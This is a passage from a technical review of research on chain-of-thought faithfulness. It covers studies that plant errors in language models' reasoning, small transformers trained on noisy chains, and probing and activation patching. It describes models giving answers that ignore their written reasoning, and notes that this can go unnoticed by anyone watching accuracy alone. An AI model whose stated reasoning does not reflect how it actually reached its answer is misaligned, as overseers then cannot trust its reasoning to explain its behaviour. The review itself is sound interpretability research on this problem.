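A single edit can also miss a number that the model does use. Suppose a chain for the pen problem mentions 96 three times and the model goes with the majority. Changing any one copy leaves two correct ones, so the prediction stays the same, even though the three copies together determine it. The experimenter therefore turned to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who act together. For number i among n numbers in the text, the value is

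φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other numbers, and v(S) is the log probability of the next token when only the numbers in S are visible. Underscores replace the rest. To see how this handles the vote, let v be 1 when at least two copies of 96 are visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding one copy out of three changes nothing. But if the copies appear one at a time in random order, the one that appears second always raises v from 0 to 1. Each copy is second a third of the time, so each gets a third of the credit.

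On one example chain, the credit was more spread out in GPT-4 than in two older models. If that holds generally, single edits understate stronger models' dependence on their chains. But one chain is little evidence, and text full of underscores is unlike the models' usual input. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the number of sets doubles with each added number.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, made the same edits, changing a number by up to 3, in the reasoning for four sets of word problems. They checked by hand that each error would change the answer if the model carried it forward. They read the continuations to separate repair, where the model says it is correcting an error, from bypass, where it returns to the correct value without comment. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the chat version of Llama 3 with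 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned for the task.

All three models recovered more often when the planted number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. The larger error led to more repair and less bypass in GPT-4, but mainly to more bypass in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. In those two models, at least, the edited number must have influenced some of the continuations where it never appears, because otherwise the size of the error should not have changed how often bypass occurred.

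Yee and colleagues also varied the location of the error in GPT-4's reasoning. The model recovered most often when the wrong number was a miscopy of an earlier one, less often when it was the result of a new calculation, and least often when they changed that result in two places. The voting account predicts this, since a second wrong copy outweighs more of the evidence for the right number.

### Easy and hard arithmetic

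Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sorted more than 21,000 continuations of edited reasoning chains into bypass, repair and propagation. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters. They kept problems that it had solved correctly in at least three steps, edited a step early, midway or late in the chain, and cut off everything after it. In their example, the original step has someone buying 3 more apples, for a total of 5+3=8, and the edit changes this to 7 more, for a total of 5+7=12. A model propagates the error if it continues with 12 apples, bypasses it if it continues with 8, and repairs it if it points out that the number in the problem is 3.

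On GSM8K, 94.5% of the continuations were bypasses, 1.6% were repairs and 3.9% propagated the error. On long arithmetic expressions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, edits to the numbers propagated 64.5% of the time. Jia and Mu conclude that the chain starts to constrain the answer as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do. Propagation also rose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from about 12% on GSM8K to 78% on the long expressions.

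The reported sixteenfold rise in Gemma mixes two kinds of edit. More than three quarters of the GSM8K edits replaced an operator, such as a plus with a minus, instead of changing a number. If the written result stays the same, as in 5−3=8, the model has no wrong number to carry forward. For changed numbers alone, the GSM8K rate was 8.6%. In a separate test that added 1 to a number, the rates were 6.1% on GSM8K and 68.1% on the long expressions. The gap is therefore still about 60 percentage points, but the increase is closer to seven- to elevenfold.

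The kind of edit also mattered. Wrong claims in words, such as a confident assertion of a false answer, propagated 6.5% of the time on GSM8K and 18.6% on the long expressions, where changed numbers propagated 64.5% of the time. In a regression by Jia and Mu, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. However, the regression's hardest category contains only edits to numbers, so it cannot measure the 46-point gap on the long expressions.

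They also counted every wrong final answer as propagation, but a model working near its limit may go wrong after any disturbance, without using the planted number. Words and numbers from the edited step reappeared more often in continuations that ended wrongly, which suggests that many of those continuations used the planted number. Checking whether each wrong answer was the one the planted number implies would have settled this.

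The distinction between bypass and repair is much less reliable. A language model assigned the labels, and the share of bypasses it found among correct continuations ranged from 4% to 89% across four different sets of instructions. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. They labelled 86 of the 119 sampled "repairs" as bypasses, because those continuations used the correct value without mentioning the error. On GSM8K, their labels almost always matched the published ones.

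The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned to reason at length before responding. It propagated only 5.1% of the errors on GSM8K, but Jia and Mu edited the solution it writes after its thinking. If the thinking was still in its context, the model could have used the correct answer there, so this result is hard to compare with the others.

How the edit is made can matter as much as which model is tested. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a GSM8K solution containing a wrong equation, such as 9×4=15. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on average. It fell by 58 points for Ministral 3B, the smallest model, and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell by 35 points, about three times the propagation rate that Jia and Mu found for the same model on the same benchmark. The solutions in *Fragile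 Thoughts* came from the dataset rather than the model being tested, and every edit made an equation's result wrong.

### When only the chain holds the current state

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task where every step has exactly one correct result and every edit one correct consequence. Four letters start in four numbered boxes, and the question lists a series of swaps. The model writes the full arrangement after each swap, following the format of three worked examples in the prompt. There were 300 problems at each of six lengths, from 2 to 24 swaps.

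Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, giving B, A, C, D. Xin might replace that line with C, A, B, D, another valid arrangement. If the next swap exchanges boxes 2 and 3, a model that follows the edit writes C, B, A, D, and one that continues from the correct arrangement writes B, C, A, D. Any other answer is a different error and does not count as following the edit.

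Xin tested 24 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, plus a compressed copy of one of them. None was fine-tuned for the task. The table gives results for five instruction-tuned models. The second column shows how often the model's own chain was correct up to the edit.

| Model | Own steps correct | Followed the edit | Returned to the true course | Other error or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
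| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5% | 18% | 3% | 79% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 85% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.6% | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 72% | 2% | 25% |

Models that were more accurate on the steps also followed the edit more often (r = 0.99 across all models). Post-training made little difference by itself. At 4 billion parameters and above, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 followed edits at rates within 3 percentage points of each other on problems where their own earlier steps were correct. At 1.7 billion parameters, the post-trained version followed edits 28 percentage points more often, but it was also much better at the task.

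The results are strong evidence that capable models follow edits on this task, but much weaker evidence for Xin's conclusion that larger models rely on their written steps more. Small models mostly lost track of the letters. They hardly ever returned to the correct steps, so they were not ignoring the chain in favour of the question. Xin tried to correct for this by counting only problems where the model's own steps were right before the edit, and the trend with size remained. But a small model can still lose track after the edit. A better baseline would be how often the same model finishes correctly from an unedited prefix of the same length.

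### Why GPT-4 recovered and Qwen3-14B did not

GPT-4 carried forward about a third of the planted errors in word problems, while Qwen3-14B carried forward nearly all of those in the box task. The studies also differ in what a model must redo to recover and in their definitions of propagation.

| Experiment | Task | Needed to recover | Counted as propagation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | GSM8K | Usually one calculation | Any wrong answer | 32% |
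| Jia and Mu, Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K, changed numbers | Usually one calculation | Any wrong answer | 8.6% |
| Jia and Mu, Gemma-2-9B-IT | Long expressions | Part of the expression | Any wrong answer | 64.5% |
| Xin, Qwen3-14B | Box swaps | Every swap so far | Only the result the edit implies | 99.6% |

The difference in scoring can't explain the gap. Some of GPT-4's wrong answers may have had nothing to do with the edit, so Xin's stricter rule could only lower its rate. Scoring does affect the apparent trend with model size in the box task. If Xin had counted every wrong answer as propagation, the smallest and largest models would all have scored at least 94%, and the trend would have almost disappeared.

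Model size is an unlikely explanation too, because Gemma-2-9B-IT is smaller than Qwen3-14B and recovered from most errors on GSM8K.

Xin's explanation is that the question in a word problem still contains the numbers used to compute the damaged result, so a capable model can recompute it. In the box task the question also contains everything needed, but after twelve swaps the model would have to redo all twelve without writing them down. Xin tested whether the models could do this by asking for the answer with no steps. With four or more swaps, even the capable models did no better than picking one of the 24 arrangements at random.

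This explains the long problems but not the short ones. In the two-swap problems, the edit always comes after the first swap, so the model would have to redo only one swap to recover. Qwen3-14B solved 58% of these problems with no steps, yet it followed all but about 7 of the 1,800 edits. Even if all the exceptions were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the edit in about 98% of them, including many where it could have recovered.

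The format may explain part of the difference between the box task and GSM8K. All three worked examples in the box prompt go straight from one arrangement to the next, with no room to remark on an error. A GSM8K chain is ordinary prose, so the model can restate a quantity or restart a calculation. The edited arrangement also looks as plausible as any other, while 12×8=100 is obviously wrong. Giving Qwen3-14B the box task in free prose would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

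### Where in the chain the error sits

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked how the effect of an error depends on its position. They changed a result in step k, such as 15×2=30 to 15×2=32, removed all the later steps and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor, divided by the typical spread of the model's logits. Then

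NLDD = 100 · (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

A value of 100 means the correct answer lost its entire lead, and a negative value means the corruption increased the lead.

They tested three instruction-tuned models on 100 problems per task. On GSM8K, the average score was 97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On ProntoQA's logic problems, Gemma scored −52, meaning that corrupting its chain made it more confident in the correct answer. The same model can evidently depend on its chain in one task and be hindered by it in another.

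On GSM8K the effect peaked at step 5 or 6, depending on the model, and then dropped sharply. Ye and colleagues call the peak the reasoning horizon and suggest that later steps contribute little. They place it at step 5 of 6, about 85% of the way through, but their results table lists eight steps for GSM8K, which would put it between 63% and 75%.

The horizon is hard to interpret because it compares a complete correct chain with one that stops at the wrong step, which combines the effect of the error with the effect of the missing steps. In the pen problem, a chain that stops at "12×8=100" lacks both the subtraction and the division. A chain that stopped at "12×8=96" would also make the model less likely to answer 19, although it contains no error. Cutting the correct chain at the same point would separate the two effects. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score at a late step may only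 mean that the earlier steps were already sufficient.

Jia and Mu let the model write the remaining steps and also found that late errors mattered less. Across all their tasks, propagation fell from 33.5% for early edits to 22.5% for late ones. Part of this drop occurs because a late edit leaves fewer steps for the error to pass through.

### Frontier models

In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (listed for ICML 2026), Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Saffarini used 30 problems and corrupted each chain of thought in four ways: adding an arithmetic error, reversing a piece of logic, swapping a fact and deleting a step. In about a fifth of the 1,320 trials, the answer did not change, although the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked to.

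Saffarini's companion paper, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, explains that the model must give two answers in this test, one that follows the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. This shows whether the model could follow the corrupted chain, which is an advantage over simply letting it continue. Unlike an ordinary continuation, the test also tells the model that the two answers may differ. By Saffarini's criterion, 56.1% of trials were faithful. The rate was 67 to 69% for the newest models, 50 to 59% for older ones and 35 to 42% for the smallest.

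This agrees with Xin's trend. It is also compatible with *Fragile Thoughts*, even though the largest models there were the least affected by errors. A strong model may be better both at following a wrong chain on request and at recovering from one when it has to produce the right answer. Saffarini's averages are weak evidence about arithmetic in particular, because they cover only 30 problems and pool arithmetic errors with the other kinds.

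Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted chain contained an error. They detected it in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without. When the chain followed a fixed "Step 1, Step 2" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, because the models only had to match text. The low rates may therefore reflect the form of the test as much as the models themselves. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Gemini 3 Flash called a planted $89 a typo without being asked to look for errors.

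### What an unmoved answer can mean

If the model still answers correctly after the edit, there are at least three possible explanations: it recomputed the result from the question, redid the calculation still written in the damaged step, or recalled the solution from training. Whether the model bypasses or repairs the error doesn't show which explanation is right, because those terms describe what it writes, not how it got the correct number. For example, a model that openly repairs the error might have recalled the right value from training, and one that bypasses the error might have recomputed the value from the question.

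Open repair is still better for a reader, who can see where the chain changed course.

One common control is to ask for the answer with no chain. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) includes this question-only condition and credits the chain only with what it adds beyond the question alone. The control shows whether the model can solve the whole problem from the question, but a model that can't do this can still use the question to redo a single step, as GPT-4 probably did in 2023.

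Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested two of these explanations, memory and recomputing from the question. They studied reasoning models, which write out long thinking before a separate final response, and planted errors such as 3+4=6 in that thinking. The models were Qwen3-4B and three derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the R1 models ended their thinking with a wrong conclusion but then gave the correct final answer in 55 to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the thinking in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the thinking in 42.7% of cases and gave the correct answer after uncorrected thinking in another 20.1%.

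The models still recovered on new problems that Phan and colleagues had not published, so memory of a public benchmark can't fully explain the recoveries. They also recovered when the researchers hid the question, so they were not relying on the question alone. Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error internally and correct it without saying so. But their controls don't rule out a simpler explanation. The thinking still contains "3+4" when the question is hidden, so a model that redoes the sum in its final response gets 7 whether or not it noticed the incorrect 6. Phan and colleagues also found that strengthening a particular pattern in the models' internal activations made the models better at identifying mistakes. This suggests that the models represent errors in some form, but not that every recovery depends on that representation.

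The models recovered far less often from their own mistakes than from planted ones. On unedited GSM8K problems, they reached a correct answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of all cases, or 5 to 11% of the cases where the reasoning was wrong, depending on the model. Models tend to make their own mistakes on problems that are hard for them, whereas planted mistakes also fall on problems they could easily solve. High recovery rates after planted mistakes are therefore not good evidence that models recover well from their own.

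A combined edit could separate the explanations in a single test. In the pen problem, change the question to 13 boxes and the first step to "11×8=100". The next result then differs for each source:

| Source of the next result | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The edited result | 100−20 | 80 |
| The question | 13×8−20 | 84 |
| The numbers in the edited step | 11×8−20 | 68 |
| Memory of the original solution | 96−20 | 76 |

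All four results divide evenly by 4, so no awkward fraction appears at the last step to hint at the error. The design's weakness is that the text now contradicts itself in two places, which could make the model more likely to correct the error. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters in a chain without changing its numbers, all three of their models recovered from the planted error more often. Any measured recovery rate may therefore depend partly on how damaged the text looks.

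## Small transformers trained on arithmetic chains that contain errors

Experiments on finished models can show whether an edited number affects the answer, but not why training made the model behave that way. Nobody knows how many of the solutions in a large model's training data contain errors, but a researcher who trains a small model from scratch on artificial chains can choose the number and kind of errors. Zhong (2026) describes such an experiment, carried out with a group of students, in *emergent reasoning*.

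### The task and its two kinds of noise

Each training example consists of a question, one written step and an answer, for instance

2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96.

All results are modulo 97, so 18−19 = −1 becomes 96. The numbers are chosen at random from 0 to 96, and each is a single token. The written step copies the 19 from the question, so it is a complete state, unlike "12×8=96" in the pen problem.

The team's standard model was a transformer with 3 layers and roughly 600,000 parameters. It trained for 62,500 steps on 2 million examples, learning to predict the written step and the answer but not the question.

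The team generated correct examples and then introduced errors into some of them. They replaced numbers in the question with random numbers with probability ε₁ and, independently, did the same to numbers in the written step with probability ε₂. They always kept the answer to the original problem. For example, 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96 might become 2×9−19 → 30−19 → 96, where only the question leads to the answer, or 5×9−19 → 18−19 → 96, where only the written step leads to it.

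These errors differ from most errors a model makes when writing its own chain. A model that mistakenly writes 30−19 will often continue with 11 and get the final answer wrong. In the team's data, an error in the step never changes the final answer, so a model trained on many such errors learns that the step is an unreliable predictor of the answer.

### Two rules that agree until someone edits the step

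Let e₁ be the question and e₂ the written step, let f(e₁) and f₂(e₂) be their correct values, and let f̂(e₁, e₂) be the model's prediction of the answer when it sees both. The team defines two ways of reasoning:

stepwise: f̂(e₁, e₂) ≈ f₂(e₂)

skip-step: f̂(e₁, e₂) ≈ f(e₁)

A stepwise model relies on its recent steps, so if the experimenter changes 18 to 30 in the example, it computes 30−19 and answers 11. A skip-step model relies on the question and still answers 96.

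Like edit (c) to the pen problem, this edit can't show whether the model is following the question or recalling a training example. Only 97³ = 912,673 questions of the form a×b−c exist, so if all the training questions had that form, 2 million random examples would include almost nine tenths of them. Distinguishing recall from calculation requires testing the model on questions absent from its training data.

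The team used two measures of how much an edit to the step matters. Let ẽ₂ be the edited step and n the number of test problems. The first measure is the average KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit:

KL shift = (1/n) Σ KL( f̂(e₁, e₂) ‖ f̂(e₁, ẽ₂) ).

The second measure, which the team calls the interventional non-flip rate, is the share of problems in which the most probable answer stays the same after an edit. The rate is 0 if every edit changed the answer and 1 if none did.

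Neither measure distinguishes a model that follows the edited step from one that is uncertain, so the team also measured how far the predictions were from three distributions: all probability on the step's result, all probability on the question's result, and equal probability on all 97 numbers.

### Where the models switch to the question

When the data contains no errors, both rules predict every answer perfectly, so the data favors neither. The models still learned to follow the step. Editing the step changed the answer essentially every time, with an average KL shift of 24.7 nats.

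The team then trained models with question noise of 1, 10, 30 and 50% and step noise from 0 to 70%. At each level of question noise, the non-flip rate stayed low until step noise passed a threshold, then rose sharply. More question noise raised the threshold. The table gives the results for four combinations.

| Question noise ε₁ | Step noise ε₂ | What the model did by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
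| 0 | 0 | Followed the step |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Followed the step |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Became uncertain when question and step conflicted |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Followed the question |

Accuracy explains most of this pattern. A model that follows the step gets about 1−ε₂ of the answers right, and one that follows the question gets about 1−ε₁, so following the question is more accurate when the step is noisier. But according to Zhong, the models kept following the step even when it was slightly noisier than the question.

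The threshold also depends on how long the model trains. Additional training generally made models rely more on the question when the step noise was high. When the two noise levels are close, switching to the question improves accuracy only a little, and the model may need many more updates to learn this harder rule. A threshold measured after 62,500 training steps could therefore be lower after a million. Training length does not affect the zero-noise result in this way, because following the question would not improve accuracy at any point.

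### Simplicity and nearness

The team attributes the preference for the step to simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler of two rules that fit the data equally well. Computing the answer from the step takes one subtraction, with 97² = 9,409 possible inputs, while computing it directly from the question takes a multiplication and a subtraction, with nearly a hundred times as many possible inputs.

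If this explanation is right, models should tolerate more noise in the step when the question is harder. The team replaced questions such as a×b−c with longer ones, (a+b)×c−d, and kept the written step as a single subtraction. With question noise at 1%, the models still followed the step at noise levels where models trained on the shorter questions had already switched to the question. The team also reduced the modulus from 97 to 29 for this test. A smaller modulus leaves fewer sums and products to learn, so the comparison isolates the effect of harder questions only if both sets of questions used modulus 29.

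But the step is also nearer to the answer than the question is, and Prystawski and colleagues' account of local structure would lead one to expect a model to use nearby text. To separate the two explanations, the team swapped the question and the step and trained on error-free chains such as

18−19 → 2×9−19 → 96.

With the order reversed, the simple expression came first and the harder one was next to the answer, but the model still got its answer from the simple expression. Edits to "18−19" changed the answer as reliably as in the original order, with an average KL shift of 26.0 nats compared with 24.7. When the model wrote the middle expression itself, it usually got it wrong because many products equal 18, but its final answers were almost always right.

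In the swapped order, the model ignored its written step and answered from the prompt. It was question-following by the definitions above, although it had learned the same simple subtraction as the model that followed its steps. This is good evidence that simplicity outweighs position when the two expressions are a few tokens apart. It provides little evidence about real chains, where hundreds of tokens may separate a step from the question and finding the right number is part of the difficulty.

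### How the reasoning changes during training

To track a model during training, the team set the question noise at 1% and the step noise at 10%. The model first learned the format, placing the operators and arrows correctly within about the first thousand updates. It then learned to follow the step, and its accuracy reached about 90%, the highest this rule allows.

In the third phase, the model began to use the question as well. It gave the common answer when the question and the step agreed, but spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they conflicted. In the example with 18 changed to 30, a model in this phase would favour neither 11 nor 96. Finally, the model learned to follow the question, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

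Accuracy was almost the same in the second and third phases, although the model's behaviour had changed. This happened because training minimises a loss based on probabilities, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. The table compares idealised versions of the three rules at these noise levels, assuming that a model following one source sets its probabilities according to how often that source is wrong.

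| Rule | Accuracy | Average loss on the answer, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the step | 90% | 0.78 |
| Use both, and spread evenly over all numbers when they conflict | 89% | 0.50 |
| Follow the question | 99% | 0.10 |

Each rule has a lower loss than the one before it, so a model that gradually reduces its loss can pass through all three in this order. The team's measurements fit this account. The loss fell throughout, and most of its sharp drops came when the phase changed. The average uncertainty of the predictions rose in the middle phase and then fell.

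Zhong sees the middle phase as an early form of the self-checking that larger language models do. The model's internal activations differed more between consistent and inconsistent chains during this phase, so they reflected the conflict. But the model could not use this to correct anything, because the format leaves no room for a comment or a second attempt, and spreading probability evenly does not determine which source is wrong.

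When both noise levels are 10% and the two sources conflict, each is right about 47% of the time, so the best prediction splits nearly all the probability between two numbers. The model trained at these levels had not reached that prediction after 62,500 updates and was still in the uncertain phase. The team suggests that it was stuck at a poor local minimum or a saddle point, where small changes to the parameters bring little or no improvement.

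The sequence of phases stayed the same with a modulus of 83 and with brackets in the questions, but the timing was much less stable. Models trained on different random samples of the same kind of data changed phase at different times, and some ended in different phases. Between 5,000 and 10,000 updates, a 5-layer model returned to ignoring edits, with no visible rise in uncertainty on the way. The middle phase reappeared when the model was given a harder task, with a modulus of 113.

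### The shortcut experiment

In a separate experiment the team asked what happens when the question contains a cue to the answer. They used chains of the form

(a−b)×c → d×c → o,

now modulo 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the value of d, so the model can skip the subtraction. The team treated 0, 2 and 19 as shortcut values of c, on the grounds that they often make the answer 0. This is true of 0, and of 19, which gives 0 half the time. With c = 2 the answer is 0 for only 2 of the 38 possible values of d, the same as for any other even number apart from 0 itself.

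The team reports the result inconsistently. In the main text, they write that the non-flip rate was lower on shortcut problems than on the full test set, and they infer that the models skipped the step more often there. But a lower rate would mean that the models skipped it less often, because edits to the step changed more answers. In the chart caption, they write that the rate became large early in training, and they take this as a sign that shortcuts undermine faithfulness. Two other measures in their appendix support the caption. On shortcut problems, the KL shift was smaller, and the model more often gave a right answer after a wrong step. "Lower" in the main text is therefore probably a slip for "higher".

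Even if the non-flip rate was higher on the shortcut problems, the models may not have skipped the step. Suppose the edit changes d and leaves c alone. When c is 0, the correct answer is 0 before and after the edit, and when c is 19, the answer stays the same about half the time. A model that followed the edited step perfectly would then have a non-flip rate of about 50% on the shortcut problems, compared with about 5% on the full set. The other two measures have the same flaw, since a wrong d multiplied by 0 still gives the right answer. A test for shortcuts would need to count only edits that change the step's correct result.

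### Does longer fine-tuning make chains less faithful?

From the phases of training, the team infers that prolonged training on written reasoning, especially supervised fine-tuning, may reduce faithfulness by encouraging models to skip steps. Their results support the narrower claim that models switched to relying on the question when the steps in the training data were less reliable than the questions. With 10% noise in the question and 1% in the step, the model still followed the step at the end of training. By then its predictions were close to the best possible for that data, so more training would not favor a switch to the question.

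*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch, for up to 200,000 updates, on error-free chains about invented entities. In one task, the model had to write out the value of some attribute, such as height, for each of several entities and then name the entity with the highest value. Midway through training, the models often gave the right answer after a wrong chain. Later in training, the chains and answers became consistent.

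However, Pengmei and colleagues did not edit the chains, so they measured whether the steps and answers were both correct, not whether one caused the other. A model that guesses among three entities will be right a third of the time, whatever steps it has written. They also gave partial credit for answers in their sorting task, which can make answers look better than chains. Their results are compatible with those of Zhong's team, because training on clean data does not push a model to rely less on its steps. Changing what a model is trained to write may matter more than how long it is trained, as it did when Jin and colleagues removed a written step from their graph task.

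Other researchers have found that models can tolerate faulty chains in training. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025), models learned to link two facts in sequence. Their accuracy hardly fell when fewer than 20% of the training examples were noisy, but above that level, noise in both links almost eliminated their ability to generalise. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that transformers trained from scratch on chains unrelated to their problems performed about as well as those trained on correct chains.

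These models could stop relying on their steps without losing accuracy. In the run with 1% question noise and 10% step noise, accuracy rose from 90% to 99% just as the model stopped using the written step, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

A more serious limit is that the chains are short. A model that skips the single step in this task has to do two operations internally, which a 3-layer model can learn. A further result from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* indicates that longer calculations are harder to do this way. Its 124-million-parameter models were trained on chains taken from other problems, so the content of their steps could not help them. They still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but their accuracy was 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen, little better than the score of about 15% from always answering zero. Models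 of the same size trained on correct chains solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems.

So noisy steps can make a model rely on the question only to the extent that it can calculate without writing steps down. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) found a similar contrast in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, using artificial tasks that chain operations on sequences. Models trained with written steps solved longer problems than any in their training data, while models trained without them failed to learn how the operations combine. They also found that the written steps had to record the current state. Zhong's team included the state in every example, but steps in ordinary word problems often record only part of it.

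The small transformers also started from random parameters, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned some arithmetic and been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning. Its existing tendencies could slow the shift towards using the question, or its greater ability to calculate internally could speed it up, as the 5-layer model's quick transition suggests. Zhong acknowledges that the broader hypothesis that low-noise chains turn pattern-matching models into causal reasoners is untested outside the artificial task. Evidence from full-size models has to come from studies such as Dalton's, which compared Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised, preference and reinforcement training.

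The warning still matters in practice because some developers fine-tune models on the models' own solutions, keeping those that reach the correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* gives STaR, a method from 2022, as an early example. This filter removes chains in which an error carried through to the answer, but keeps those in which the model wrote a wrong step and still reached the right answer. Zhong's team planted errors of this second kind. Lewkowycz and colleagues' estimate of 8% for Minerva roughly indicates how common they could be. The questions in such data contain few errors, so the steps would be less reliable than the questions. The small transformers stopped using their steps under this condition when the problems were short enough to solve internally.

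## Replacing internal activations to find where a result comes from

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the text and inferred from the output which number the model had used. They can also examine the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a transformer layer produces at each token, and it feeds into the computation at later layers and later tokens. A linear probe tests whether a value can be read from these states, and activation patching tests whether the output depends on them.

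### How the two methods work

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state h and predicts something about the problem, such as the value of a variable:

predicted digit = argmax (W·h + b).

The expression in brackets gives each digit a score, and argmax picks the digit with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b, not the language model. The probe can do little more than add up weighted numbers, so high accuracy suggests that the model had already computed the digit. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the digit, since Merin's classifiers could also identify irrelevant digits.

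In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one problem and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a second problem and overwrites some of the states with the saved ones. If the output changes to the first problem's answer, the output depends on the replaced states. A patch in the lowest layers acts much like an edit to the text, because the higher layers take the patched states as input.

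A patch can also simply damage the model's predictions. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) therefore compares patches to the chain with matched control patches. Another safeguard is to count a patch as successful only if it changes the output to one particular wrong answer, which general damage would rarely produce.

### Reading the answer before and during the chain

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used both methods on problems such as

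A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?

The model's chain restates both equations and then writes B=5. Next it repeats A=1+B, fills in the value of B to get A=1+5, and ends with A=6.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They put three solved problems in the prompt rather than fine-tuning it for the task, and it solved every test problem of this type.

They trained a separate probe for each variable at each token and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. Before the chain began, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time. During the chain, the best one was right 97.4% of the time in one of their tables and 100% in another. For B, accuracy was 50.5% before the chain and 100% during it.

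The 17.9% is probably no better than guessing. Kudo and colleagues repeated the test on eight other models. The nine models ranged from 3 to 34 billion parameters, and five scored exactly 17.8%, the score to expect from probes that always predict the most common digit.

The near-perfect accuracy during the chain is less informative than it looks. The probes for B first passed 90% at the token just before the model writes the 5. A language model's output layer is linear, so a model about to write the right digit must already represent it in a form that a linear probe can read. The low accuracy before the chain is the evidence against a predetermined answer, though the model might still store the answer in a form that linear probes can't read.

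Probe results can also depend on how researchers choose the test problems. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reported much higher accuracy before the chain, 99.7% for B and 54.7% for A. In the 2026 version, no sum from a probe's training problems appears in its test problems, so a probe can't score well by memorising that 2 and 3 go with 5. This stricter separation is a likely reason for the lower accuracy in the 2026 version.

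Qwen2.5-7B could often do the whole calculation without writing it down. When the solved problems in the prompt gave only the answer, it was still right 77.8% of the time. The probes also read more from the question when the chain was shorter:

| What the model writes | Correct answers | B read before the output | A read before the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| B=5, A=6 | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
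| A=6 | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

The model apparently does more of the calculation in advance when it will have less room to write. Its low accuracy before a full chain therefore reflects how it calculates when it will write out its steps, and doesn't mean that it needs those steps for every problem of this kind.

### Replacing an equation

The probes could read B from the question about half the time, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that early value when it writes B=5. To find out, Kudo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 test problems and replaced blocks of its hidden states, one at a time, with states from a different problem. Each block covered one equation and four layers.

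In their example, the model solves A=2+B, B=1+3, where B is 4 and A is 6. The replacement activations come from a run on A=1+B, B=2+4, where B is 6 and A is 7. The replacement succeeds if the model's next result changes to the one from the second problem. The researchers supplied the chain of thought up to that result and let the model write only the next number.

The table shows what happened for two of the results in the original example.

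| Result the model writes next | Equation replaced | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in "B=5" | "B=2+3" as restated in the chain | Changed |
| 5 in "B=5" | "B=2+3" in the question | Almost none |
| 5 in "A=1+5" | "B=5" in the chain | Changed |
| 5 in "A=1+5" | "B=2+3" in the question | Almost none |

Patching succeeded in three places: the equation the model was writing, the last equation that stated the information needed for a calculation, and the last equation that gave the value of the variable it needed. The final answer also depended strongly on the chain of thought and very little on the question.

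When the model wrote the 5 in "A=1+5", replacing the chain's "B=2+3" had no strong effect either. Kudo and colleagues infer that the model takes the 5 from "B=5" rather than adding 2 and 3 again. In the pen problem, the 96 in "96−20" would then come from the written result, not from the "12×8" beside it.

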